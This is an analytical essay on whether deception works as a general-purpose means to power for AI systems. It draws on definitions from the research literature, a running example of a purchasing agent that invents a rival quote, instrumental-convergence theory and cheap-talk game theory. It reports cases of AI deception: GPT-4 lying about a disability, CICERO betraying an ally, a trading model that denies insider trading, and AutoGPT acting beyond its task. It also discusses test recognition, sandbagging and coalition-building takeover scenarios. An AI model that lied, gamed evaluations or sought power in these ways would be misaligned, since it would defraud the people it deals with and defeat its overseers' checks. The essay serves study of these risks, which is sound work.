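# Deception as a means to power in AI systems, and how it depends on their other abilities

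## What do deception, persuasion and power mean when the actor is an AI system?

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines AI deception as an AI system systematically creating false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The paper surveys over a dozen systems that had learned to deceive. Pluribus, a poker program, bluffed human players into folding. AlphaStar, which plays the war game StarCraft II, sent troops towards places it had no plan to attack. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, told a human worker it had a vision disability so that he would solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle for it. Much of the current concern is about agents, which are AI systems, usually language models with tools such as email, that take a series of actions towards a goal.

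In 2024 Park argued that deception is useful to an AI system in much the same way that money is useful to a person, since it helps with almost any goal and its gains can be used to gain more. Whether he is right depends on how well AI systems deceive, how readily they do it and what they gain from it. These factors can vary separately, so a system may be good at deceiving but seldom do it, or may deceive often and gain nothing.

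### One invented quote

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy cardboard boxes. A supplier asks $10,000 for a batch. The agent replies that a rival has offered the same boxes for $9,000, although no rival has offered anything. The supplier lowers its price to $9,100.

Lying means asserting something one believes to be false. The traditional philosophical definition adds that the speaker must intend the listener to believe the statement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Deceiving someone requires that they form a false belief, so if the supplier doesn't believe the rival quote and holds at $10,000, the agent has lied but has deceived nobody.

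The agent could also deceive without lying. It could truthfully write that it is talking to other suppliers, but word this to suggest that one of them has made an offer. Philosophers call this paltering. It could post a request for bids on a site the supplier watches, with no plan to buy there, which is a feint like AlphaStar's. Or it could avoid mentioning that the company has no other supplier it can turn to.

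Persuasion means changing what someone believes or prefers through information, argument or framing. The agent might point out that the company pays within ten days and expects to double its order next year. If both claims are true, this is honest persuasion. The invented quote also persuades through information, but the information is false. Studies of AI also use the word "manipulation", which has no settled meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* groups existing accounts by whether they treat it as trickery, pressure, or influence that bypasses reason. A finding about manipulation may therefore concern deception, or it may concern forms of pressure such as guilt trips and nagging.

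Coercion changes what someone does by making them worse off or threatening to. An agent that refused to pay for last month's delivery until the price came down would be coercing the supplier. "Cut the price or we buy elsewhere" is harder to classify. A threat proposes to make someone worse off than some baseline, and Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes two baselines, what would normally happen and what morality requires. A supplier that was counting on the order would lose something it expected, but not something the company owed it. The invented quote uses this pressure by making the company seem likely to leave when it has no other seller, so the lie makes an otherwise empty threat credible.

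### Does a deceiver need beliefs and intentions?

Park and colleagues define deception as a regular pattern of behaviour that creates false beliefs, where some outcome that the system's training promoted, such as winning or pleasing users, explains the pattern. A purchasing agent that invents quotes across hundreds of negotiations, and pays less as a result, fits this definition, but a single invented quote isn't enough. The definition deliberately doesn't require AI systems to have beliefs or goals, because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether they have either, and the false beliefs they create cause harm either way.

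Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, keep the older view that deception is intentional, but they define belief and intention by behaviour, so that nobody has to look inside the machine. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the claim to be false. It intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting: had the effect already come about, it would have done something else. A signaller then deceives a target about a claim when three conditions hold:

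1. The signaller intends to bring about the target's decision.
2. The target believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. The signaller does not believe the claim.

Their worked example is a small war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It can defend or retreat. An enemy watches, then attacks or holds off, and wants to attack only a weak army. The army gains 2 for escaping attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which for a weak army is retreat. Suppose the enemy attacks whenever the army retreats. A weak army then gets 1 for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends. When the enemy sees the army defend, it does best to hold off, because nine armies in ten are strong. If the army is weak, it has deceived the enemy. It defends in order to prevent the attack, and the enemy acts on the false belief that the army is strong.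 By the behavioural test, the army does not hold that belief itself, because it defends whatever its type. The definition excludes honest mistakes, so a tennis umpire who misjudges a ball and announces the wrong call misleads the player but does not deceive anyone.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception more broadly, as any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, whether through fabrication, omission or true statements with a misleading slant. This includes even the citations a chatbot makes up without pursuing any goal.

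A small change to the purchasing agent makes these definitions conflict. Suppose training has left it with a habit of mentioning a rival quote in every negotiation, even when the supplier has already agreed to the lowest price the agent could hope for. Suppliers believe the claim, and the agent still pays less on average. This is deception under Park and colleagues' definition, since the pattern creates false beliefs and exists because low prices earned reward. Ward and colleagues' definition excludes it, because the agent would have sent the same message even if it had already secured the price cut, so the price cut was not its reason for sending it. Shi and colleagues would count the habit as deception and label it "behavioural" rather than "strategic".

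The definitions also differ on whether silence can be deception. The supplier writes, "You must have other offers, so I'll do $9,100", and the agent accepts. Shi and colleagues' definition covers this, because the agent's silence maintains a false belief. Ward and colleagues require that the signaller cause the belief, which the agent did not, and Park and colleagues' phrase "inducement of false beliefs" fits poorly. This difference affects how to read published rates of AI deception. They are mostly rates of producing falsehoods, because all 50 of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that Shi and colleagues surveyed tested fabrication and only 18% tested omission.

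Some researchers think that a purely behavioural definition of deception leaves out the part that matters most for safety. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and cannot stop doing so. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, and whine when it has no need to go out. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. An experimenter can test whether the dog is more like the poker player by making the owner visibly sceptical and seeing whether the whining stops. If it does, the dog is showing some theory of mind, the ability to represent what others know, believe and want. An experimenter could test the purchasing agent in the same way, by letting it learn that the supplier can look up rival prices and seeing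 whether it stops inventing quotes.

Smith and colleagues admit that clear results are hard to get with language models. Observers can often infer what an animal believes from what it does because they have a fair idea of what it wants. With a language model, they are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and its apparent beliefs change with the wording of the prompt. A model in a fictional scenario may also only be playing its assigned role. Park and colleagues reply that a system that slips into a deceptive role still misleads people. They also make the stronger claim that some systems do have goals, arguing that goals explain their behaviour so well. For example, CICERO, Meta's program for playing the board game *Diplomacy*, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England protection there, an order of events that a change of mind cannot explain.

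Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs it will trade and deny it, and the transcript will look like a cover-up, although the program did not select the denial for its effect on anyone. The example is a reason not to diagnose deception from a single transcript. It is a weaker objection to Park and colleagues, who require a pattern that serves some outcome, because the coin flips serve none. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two falsehoods, denying a trade that took place, which protects the gains, and confessing to a trade that never took place, which protects nothing. A system that favours only the first is responding to what it would gain by misleading.

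The behavioural definition is enough for working out what deception gains, because the supplier gives up the $900 whether the agent schemed or repeated a habit. Forecasting when a system will deceive requires telling the two apart. A habit appears in situations that resemble training, whether or not it helps the system there. Deception is strategic when a system selects it because it advances a goal in the situation at hand. Only strategic deception could work as an all-purpose tool, since it can appear wherever deceiving would help, including in situations that training never covered.

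### Power, and means to many ends

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that one actor has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something they would not have done anyway. He measured this power as M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability of the response if the powerful actor does something and p₂ the probability if it does not. In his example, his student Jones has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.98. Similarly, suppose an AI agent tells suppliers about a rival quote it has invented. If four in ten cut their price, and one in ten would have cut it anyway, the agent's power over the suppliers with respect to that price is 0.3.

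Dahl had people and institutions in mind, but his calculation of power also applies to software, and it doesn't depend on intention. He separated the base of power, meaning the resources an actor can exploit, from the means of exploiting them. In the purchasing example, the message is the means, and the base is the supplier's trust in what buyers write and its inability to check it. An agent that gets caught deceiving the supplier can use up that base.

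AI researchers often define power more broadly. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalises it as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, which need not involve influence over anybody. The supplier's concession counts as power in Dahl's sense, but whether it makes the agent more able to achieve goals depends on who keeps the $900. If the saving returns to the company's account, only the company gains. If the agent controls a budget, it can spend the money on whatever goal it is pursuing.

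Money is a general-purpose means because it helps with many different goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) formalises this idea and applies it to power. The paper considers a perfectly rational agent whose final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Something is a "convergent instrumental goal" if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney shows that power, on several definitions, qualifies to some degree. He also proves that many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. The prediction that an agent will pursue power is firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

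An agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An invented quote would help almost any purchasing agent, but whether a particular agent sends one depends on what else its training has led it to care about, or at least to act as if it cared about.

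### Training, capability and propensity

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of human text. People lie, haggle and bluff in writing, so this training alone can teach a model what a bluff looks like and when people use one. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model produces answers or sequences of actions, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI*, a blog post, describes two ways in which the scores can favour deception. Human judges may give higher marks to answers that flatter them or confirm what they already think, and an agent rewarded for increasing a bank balance may learn to trick strangers into wiring it money. A purchasing agent scored on the money it saves has a milder version of that second incentive, because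 an invented quote scores as well as a real one unless somebody checks. Agents in simulated businesses have invented such quotes. Training can also teach honesty, when judges catch the lies and mark them down. The post claims only that we should expect some deception from capable systems if developers take no specific steps against it.

Capability is what a system can do when it tries or is instructed to, and propensity is how often it does it without being told to. A measured rate of lying can reflect either. Suppose testers run 1,000 negotiations and find a believable invented quote in 30 of them. That 3% could come from a model that can bluff reliably but rarely does, or from one that constantly tries to bluff but usually produces muddled text. Chance also affects the rate. A model scores each possible next token, and the software often draws one at random in proportion to the scores.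 Shkolnikov points out that a model that strongly favours the truthful sentence will therefore sometimes produce the false one. The prompt matters too. When researchers had GPT-4 play a stock trader with an inside tip, the rate of illegal trades changed substantially as they varied the instructions from permissive to strongly discouraging.

Testers can separate some of these causes. They can measure capability by ordering the agent to bluff and seeing whether suppliers believe it. They can measure propensity by leaving bluffing out of the instructions and seeing whether the agent bluffs anyway. By varying whether citing a rival quote would lower the price, they can also check whether the agent lies more when lying would help it. An agent with enough situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is, where it is running and who it is dealing with, could distort both measurements. It might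 recognise the test and negotiate honestly until it is over, or bluff badly on purpose when told to bluff.

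## Does deception convert into power the way money does?

In May 2024, days after *Patterns* published the survey of AI deception, Park told the Spanish newspaper El País that "just as money translates into power", so do many AI capabilities, including deception (*Why it is so dangerous for AI to learn how to lie*). He was talking about a future system that surpasses people at most economically and strategically important tasks. He said it would be expert at the things rich people do to gain influence, such as giving politicians incomplete or false information, financing disinformation and using the law to evade responsibility. His biggest fear was that it would use deception to form "an ever-growing coalition of human allies" and gain power through them, for a purpose nobody would discover until afterwards.

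In the survey itself, Park and colleagues describe wealth paying for deception, whereas the claim in the interview is that the ability to deceive brings in resources. They observe that wealthy actors throughout history have used deception to increase their power, by lobbying politicians with selected information, funding misleading research and manipulating the legal system. They suggest that AI systems that controlled most of the economy's resources could do the same and leave the people nominally in charge as figureheads. The two claims are compatible, since deception could earn money that pays for more deception. But evidence that wealthy actors can use deception to gain power doesn't show that an actor without money can use it to become rich.

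Park and colleagues also divide power into soft power, which works through appeal, prestige and positive persuasion, and hard power, which works through coercion. They say that deception promotes both. An AI system could gain soft power by acting as someone's girlfriend or boyfriend, leading a religion or running a media campaign, and false claims could help it in any of these roles. Their example for hard power is Iraq's use of decoys and model tanks in the First Gulf War. Decoys would be little use to a country without a real army, so this kind of deception adds to power that the deceiver already has.

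### The argument in five premises

Park and his co-authors do not number the steps of their argument. It needs at least five premises:

1. Deceiving people changes what they do.
2. Changing what people do in this way helps with a wide range of goals.
3. The deceiver can keep what it gains, as money, allies or authority, and use it to gain more.
4. As AI systems become more capable, deceiving costs them less and works more often.
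5. Some AI systems will have goals that deception serves, and will deceive to reach them.

It is nearly a conceptual truth that deceiving people changes what they do when the false belief is relevant to a choice they are making. A supplier that thinks it is about to lose an order has a reason to cut its price. How often it does so is an empirical question, and Dahl's measure of power expresses the answer as a number. Whether deceiving helps with many goals is mostly a conceptual question, which philosophers have tried to settle with decision theory. The other three premises are empirical. Whether gains accumulate depends on the memory, money and permissions that people give the system. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh and has no bank account can't keep $900 or an ally. The premises about capability and goals are also partly forecasts.

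Park's argument relies heavily on AI systems becoming more capable. Replying to people who call him a pessimist, he says that the only reasonable way to dismiss AI deception is to assume it will stay at its current level, as Primicias' *Afirmación preocupante* reports in Spanish. This is a fair challenge to anyone who was reassured by how clumsily the systems of 2024 lied. But it doesn't show that better deception would bring more power, because the people it targets may also get better at checking.

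### How much like money is it?

In *Money and Power* (1971), Baldwin applied Dahl's distinction between power and its base to economics. He argued that money is a resource that will very probably give its holder purchasing power over a wide range of goods and sellers, rather than purchasing power itself. Both the probability and the range can vary, so "moneyness" comes in degrees. An American quarter doesn't work in a French vending machine, and money can't buy certain kinds of friendship. We can therefore ask how much moneyness deception has.

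Deception can lower a price, win a vote or get a safety reviewer to approve a release, but any single lie has few uses. The same $900 buys cardboard or legal advice, whereas a story about a rival box supplier works only on someone who sells boxes. Every new target needs a new lie, fitted to what that person wants and can't check. Only the skill carries over from one target to the next, so the general-purpose means in Park's comparison must be the ability to deceive, which is more like knowing how to sell than like cash.

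In one respect, skill at deception lasts better than money, because using it doesn't use it up. A buyer who spends $900 no longer has it, but an agent that has bluffed one supplier can bluff the next just as well, and a company can run a thousand copies of that agent. The false beliefs the agent creates are harder to maintain than money in an account, because it has to remember its story and may have to add to it. If it claims to have an offer from a rival and the supplier asks who the rival is, the agent needs a name, and then perhaps a web page and a phone number.

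People accept money they have no direct use for because somebody else will accept it from them, and Baldwin treats this as the difference between monetary exchange and barter. Lies don't circulate this way. The supplier accepts the story about the rival because it believes the story, and it gets nothing it can trade elsewhere. The agent also can't transfer its credibility to another buyer, because the supplier was trusting this particular company. The agent could teach another agent how to bluff, but that agent would have to rely on whatever trust it already had.

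Park's comparison works better for reinvestment. A purchasing agent with its own budget could spend the $900 on a website for the imaginary rival, which would make the next bluff more believable. People who believe the agent can also vouch for it to others, which can bring it more allies. But unlike a bank balance, a coalition that rests on false beliefs is vulnerable to any member finding out and telling the rest. If each ally independently has a 5% chance of discovering the truth in a given year, there is a 64% chance that at least one in a group of 20 will.

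Money and deception differ most in what happens when other people know about them. A supplier becomes more willing to deal when it learns that the buyer has $10,000 in the bank, but if it learns that the agent invented the rival quote, it may demand its $900 back and will doubt the agent's later statements, even true ones. Most lies stop working once their target recognizes them, whereas money works because everyone recognizes it. Poker is a partial exception, since players who know that an opponent sometimes bluffs still can't tell which bets are bluffs. In other settings, whether the gain from a lie outweighs the lost trust depends largely on how likely the lie is to be detected and how often the two sides will deal with each other again.

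### Trust as the closer counterpart

A liar who gets caught loses trust, and trust resembles money more closely than deception does. The sociologist Talcott Parsons came close to saying this in 1963, when he described influence in *The Concept of Influence* as a generalised medium of persuasion, analogous to money, that can convince people independently of any particular piece of information. He treated political power the same way in a companion paper. A speaker with influence in this sense doesn't have to produce evidence for every statement, just as a buyer with cash doesn't have to offer each seller goods that the seller wants.

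Trust has the money-like properties that deception lacks. A supplier that trusts a buyer will believe what it says about delivery dates and creditworthiness as well as rival offers. Trust builds up over years of dealings, and a reference can pass some of it on to a third party. Publicity doesn't harm it, since a reputation consists of what other people know. Baldwin lists an honest face and a reputation for honesty among the resources that sometimes serve almost as well as cash for buying things. A buyer that asks for credit and then pays on time ends up more trusted than before, whereas spending money always leaves it with less.

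On this view, the invented quote is more like a forged banknote than like money. It imitates the truthful statements that taught suppliers to take rival quotes seriously. Deception can still work, just as forgery can make people rich. But forged notes are worth something only while most notes are genuine, and each discovered forgery makes people warier of real ones. If every purchasing agent invented rival quotes, suppliers would stop responding to them, and honest buyers with real offers would lose out along with the liars.

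Parsons's critics give a reason to be cautious about the comparison with trust. Baldwin thought that Parsons had not clearly distinguished power from the means of exercising it. He also recalled that the sociologist James Coleman at first objected to comparing influence with money, because influence is an effect and money is a way of producing one. That objection does not apply if trust is the resource and influence is what a speaker achieves with it. A more serious complaint is that Parsons neglected force. In *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968), Anthony Giddens accused him of setting aside most of his disagreements with theories that base power on coercion. Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, argued that power is a concrete capacity that rests on command of force and exists before anyone recognises it as lawful.

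Some of what a liar can gain doesn't depend on anyone continuing to believe the lie. Suppose the purchasing agent falsely tells an employee that the finance director wants it to have authority over payments, and the employee grants it. When the employee learns the truth a week later, the agent loses its credibility, but it keeps the authority until someone revokes it, and it may have moved the money by then. Help from an ally is less durable if it rests only on a false belief, because it stops when the ally learns the truth. Deception therefore converts into lasting power most easily when one successful lie yields something that other people can't take back. The coalition that Park fears would be fragile unless its members handed over something irrevocable before they discovered the deception.

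### Do many goals favour deceiving?

To match money, deception would have to help AI systems with very different goals, including goals that nobody foresaw. The underlying idea goes back to Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that an agent can reach almost any goal more easily with more space, time, matter and energy. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis. He claimed that certain intermediate aims would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.

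The thesis can apply to an agent that has no special urge to deceive. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of airline passengers, who buy tickets because they want to get somewhere and don't need to love buying tickets. Under the entry's test, a means is convergent only if no alternative does better for most goals. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco may be better than not going, but it is a poor choice if someone else sells the ticket for $400. Acquiring resources probably passes the test because it is so general, while acquiring them by mining with pickaxes probably doesn't. Deception seems closer to mining with pickaxes, because it competes with honest persuasion, threats, payment and doing the work oneself. It could help with nearly every goal and still be the best choice for few of them.

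In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises the related difficulty that arguments of this kind need an account of what it means to promote a goal. An invented quote promotes the goal of cheap boxes if the alternative is to say nothing, but it may not if the alternative is to offer early payment for a discount.

An agent may pass up something useful because of scruples, like Thorstad's about robbing banks, or because it would have to give up something it values more. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), remarks that he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. He then tests the convergence thesis formally by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He represents our ignorance by giving each possible outcome a random value, and asks what the agent would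 choose. In a one-off choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or several stages, it leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its current desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources, and concludes that the thesis contains grains of truth but is "mostly false".

The lean towards certainty counts slightly against lying. Suppose the agent can pay the asking price, walk away, or try a bluff that has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of exposure. Paying and walking away each have a certain outcome, so the value of each is a single random draw with standard deviation σ. The value of bluffing is 0.8 times one draw plus 0.2 times another, so if the draws are independent, its standard deviation is only σ√(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.82σ. An option whose value varies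 less is less often the best of three. If the draws are also normally distributed, bluffing is best about 32% of the time, and paying and walking away about 34% each. The effect is small, and it assumes we know nothing about the agent's desires. But companies build purchasing agents to want cheap boxes, or to act as if they did, and Gallow grants that training an agent for a task may well make it more likely to want to perform that task.

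Tarsney replies to Gallow and Thorstad with a model in which the case for seeking resources is stronger. He equates an agent's power with the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. More money, energy or computing power can, in an idealised case, widen this range in every direction, so that the agent can do better whatever it wants. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will then choose the extra resources. It will also give up its present position for a gamble with a probability p of a bad outcome and 1 − p of a stronger position, if p is small enough. Lying for money is a gamble of this kind, where p is the chance that somebody finds out.

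How small p must be depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney contrasts an "easy to please" agent, which finds most outcomes nearly perfect, with a "hard to please" one, which finds most of them nearly worthless. The easy-to-please agent mainly wants to avoid a few disasters, so the chance of exposure may deter it from lying. The hard-to-please agent has little to lose, so it may lie even when the lie will probably fail.

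Gallow and Tarsney reach different results partly because they describe outcomes differently. In Tarsney's model, the agent cares only about how things end up, so it values cheap boxes equally whether it bargained honestly or lied to get them. Gallow lets the agent care about the act as well. He would count the two cases as separate outcomes with independent values, so an agent might dislike the lie however much it earned. Tarsney acknowledges that he leaves such preferences out, but suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still choose the option that gives them more power more often than not. This reply is weaker for language models, whose attitudes to lying aren't random, because developers train them to be honest and sometimes accidentally reward falsehoods.

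Even agents that pursue power may not pursue much of it. Thorstad separates the claim that many agents will pursue power from the more extreme claim that they will pursue enough to disempower humanity. He thinks the extreme claim is needed for Carlsmith's six-premise argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which runs from the feasibility of powerful AI agents to existential catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor. Deception also comes in degrees. An agent that invents a quote to save $900 would not necessarily deceive its developers to escape their control, just as most people who have bluffed in a negotiation have never committed a serious fraud. The claim that many agents will pursue power is enough to predict some lying for gain, but Park's scenario of an AI system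 recruiting allies to take power needs the extreme claim.

Thorstad doubts that AI systems will develop such dangerous goals. He says the programs known to have learned the wrong goal from training were often very simple, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Language models understand what people want much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This answer is weak evidence about a system that might deceive, because a system with such a plan would have reason to give the same answer. Thorstad himself notes earlier in the paper that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to tell us.

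### Speculation, design and responsibility

Science Media Centre Spain's *Study claims current AI systems are already capable of tricking and manipulating* (2024) collects several other objections that experts raised as soon as the survey came out. Michael Rovatsos, professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, called the discussion of long-term implications highly speculative because it makes many additional assumptions about what may or may not happen. This is true of the growing coalition and the human figureheads, which require AI systems that nobody had built and goals that nobody had observed. It is less true of the claim that someone can gain from a lie, which doesn't require superintelligence.

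Rovatsos also said that AI systems have no concept of deception and use whatever options improve their results, so designers can prevent cheating only by removing it as an option. This is easy for some systems. A bidding program that can send only a price cannot invent a rival quote. In ordinary language, however, a sentence such as "Another supplier has offered $9,000" can be honest or dishonest, depending on whether the offer exists. A designer could forbid the agent to mention rivals, which would also stop it from bargaining honestly with real offers, or could require it to attach the rival's written quote. Under either rule, the agent could still exaggerate next year's order. The more general remedy is to train systems to be honest, but Park told El País that nobody could yet do this reliably with large language models. Meta had tried it with CICERO and failed.

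Rovatsos and Park disagree less than they first appear to about whether deception will cause humans to lose control of AI. Rovatsos wasn't convinced that it would if designers applied appropriate rigour, but he added that companies were releasing systems without such safety checks. They disagree mainly about how far careful design could solve the problem.

Rovatsos also pointed out that bluffing is normal in poker and backstabbing is normal in *Diplomacy*, and that human players know this when they sit down, which is a good reason not to treat a program's bluffs as misconduct. The games are also limited in what they can show about power, because conquering a *Diplomacy* board gives a program no control over anything else. *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, a short version of the survey's case published in The Conversation, responds that abilities developed for games can still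 spread to other products. A cardboard supplier may expect haggling, but it hasn't agreed to let buyers invent offers.

Daniel Chávez Heras, a lecturer in digital culture at King's College London, put the responsibility on people. He said the systems in the survey performed as they were supposed to, because they worked in environments where deception can be an advantage. He found it more surprising that their designers didn't expect this. He argued that whoever gives a system its goals is part of the system, and that moral agency is spread across the people and organisations that make and use it. He asked which is more deceptive, a program that excels at *Diplomacy* or a company that tried to persuade the public that the program wouldn't lie to win. James Hendler, a computer scientist, takes a similar view in Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?*, saying that AI systems have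 no desires or intentions.

The objection seems right about who is to blame in the purchasing agent's case. The company chose to score the agent on the money it saved, and owes the supplier an apology and $900. But the supplier has lost the money whoever is at fault, so the objection doesn't refute the argument that deception converts into power. It does matter for who gains the power. A firm with ten thousand lying purchasing agents could grow rich without any of the agents gaining anything, unless they controlled some of the money and used it for something the firm didn't want.

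Park and colleagues think AI systems already pursue goals that nobody gave them. In one of their examples, from 2023, a user told AutoGPT, an agent that runs on ChatGPT, to research advisers who were marketing a certain kind of improper tax avoidance scheme. It did so, then decided on its own to try to alert the British tax authority. The case involved no deception and brought the agent no power, and one could read the extra step as an overzealous version of the task. Chávez Heras could fairly reply that the user was still responsible for what the agent did. But Park and colleagues are worried about control, and people can be responsible for a system they don't control.

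## When does a lie pay, and when does it stop paying?

A supplier that catches the purchasing agent inventing a quote can withdraw its discount and stop believing what the agent writes. The agent is therefore making a bet. Let s be the probability that the supplier believes the lie, and G what the agent gains if it does. If the supplier sees through the lie, the agent loses L at once, and also V, the value of the supplier's trust in later dealings. If saying nothing counts as zero, the lie pays on average when

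sG > (1 − s)(L + V)

or, rearranged, when s is greater than (L + V)/(G + L + V).

Suppose that, in hundreds of dollars, G = 10, L = 2 and V = 30. G is then slightly more than the $900 price cut, L could be a surcharge on the present order, and V could be the credit and goodwill that a regular customer would enjoy over the next few years. The agent needs s above 32/42, or about 0.76. A buyer who deals once, under a name nobody will see again, has V = 0 and needs s above only 2/12, or about 0.17. A story that fools one supplier in four (s = 0.25) is therefore profitable on average only for the one-time buyer.

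V depends largely on how long the dealings are likely to continue. Suppose trust is worth 10 on every later order, and after each order there is a fixed chance of another:

| Chance of another order | Expected later orders | V | s the liar needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 3 in 4 | 3 | 30 | 0.76 |
| 9 in 10 | 9 | 90 | 0.90 |

Skill raises s, and the same increase in s is worth more to an agent with more to lose. Ten extra percentage points add 4.2 to the regular customer's expected result, but only 1.2 to the stranger's. Anonymity removes V, and often much of L too, since a supplier can't surcharge a buyer it can't find. Scale multiplies the average result of each lie, whether that is a gain or a loss. At s = 0.8, a regular customer gains 1.6 per lie on average, so a thousand copies of the agent, each lying once to its own supplier, gain 1,600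 on average. At s = 0.7, they lose 2,600. These totals assume that the suppliers never share information with each other.

The condition leaves out the agent's other options. If an offer to pay early would certainly win a $400 discount, the lie's expected gain has to exceed $400 rather than zero, so s must exceed 0.86. The condition also leaves out lies that are discovered later. Suppose nine in ten suppliers believe the quote, but one in five of those believers finds out the truth a month later. The agent keeps the discount but still loses L and V, so its expected gain falls from $580 to $4.

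All this applies only to strategic deception, not to a trained habit of citing rivals.

### When words cost nothing

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, places most theories of communication at one of two extremes. In one, speakers can withhold information but can't lie. In the other, which economists call cheap talk, speakers can say anything at no direct cost and listeners can't verify it. Much of what a language model writes is close to cheap talk, because a false sentence takes no more effort to generate than a true one.

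In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied cheap talk between a well-informed speaker and a listener who wants something slightly different. They found that the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and that talk is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, but the theorem stands.

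Suppose the purchasing agent has to forecast next year's order, which is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 1 million boxes. Only the agent knows the true figure. The supplier wants to prepare exactly enough capacity for the order. The agent wants capacity for 100,000 extra boxes as a cushion, which costs it nothing, so its bias b is 0.1 in millions of boxes. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the capacity it wants and the capacity the supplier prepares.

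If the supplier took every forecast literally, the agent would add 0.1 to each. A supplier that expected this would subtract 0.1, so the agent would add 0.2, and no exact figure could remain credible. The agent can still be believed if it sends a vaguer message, "small" for an order below 0.3 or "large" for one above. The supplier then prepares for the average order in that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An agent whose order will be exactly 0.3 wants capacity of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so either message serves it equally well. Agents with smaller orders prefer to say "small" and agents with larger orders prefer to say "large", so all of them tell the truth.

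Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a graduate course at MIT, gives the general rule for the boundaries between messages:

aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ − aₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, the two ranges have lengths 0.3 and 0.7. Three messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/12 (about 0.083), and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. With two messages, the boundary is at 1/2 − 2b, which reaches zero at b = 0.25. Once the bias is that large, the agent's messages carry no information, and the supplier does best to prepare for 0.5 whatever the agent writes.

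The ability to lie also hurts the agent. Its average loss with two messages is about 0.041, but if it could commit to reporting the exact figure, the supplier would believe it and the loss would be 0.01. It would do even better with a supplier that believed everything, because it could add 0.1 to nearly every forecast and get exactly the capacity it wanted.

An invented rival quote is harder to sustain than an inflated forecast. The agent wants a lower price whether or not the rival exists, and according to Wolitzky, no message can carry information when the speaker always wants the same response. A supplier that understood the agent's interests and couldn't check the quote would ignore it.

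Suppliers sometimes cut their prices when a buyer quotes a rival offer, because some buyers are honest. Suppose 30% of buyers, honest or not, have a rival offer. Honest buyers mention an offer only if they have one, while dishonest buyers always mention one. The supplier cuts its price if a quote is more likely to be real than invented. If 80% of buyers are honest, 44% of all buyers quote an offer and about 68% of those quotes are real, so the supplier cuts its price and the liars profit. If fewer than four in seven buyers are honest, most quotes are false and the supplier doesn't cut its price for anyone. Liars therefore profit only when listeners are credulous or can't tell a liar from an honest speaker.

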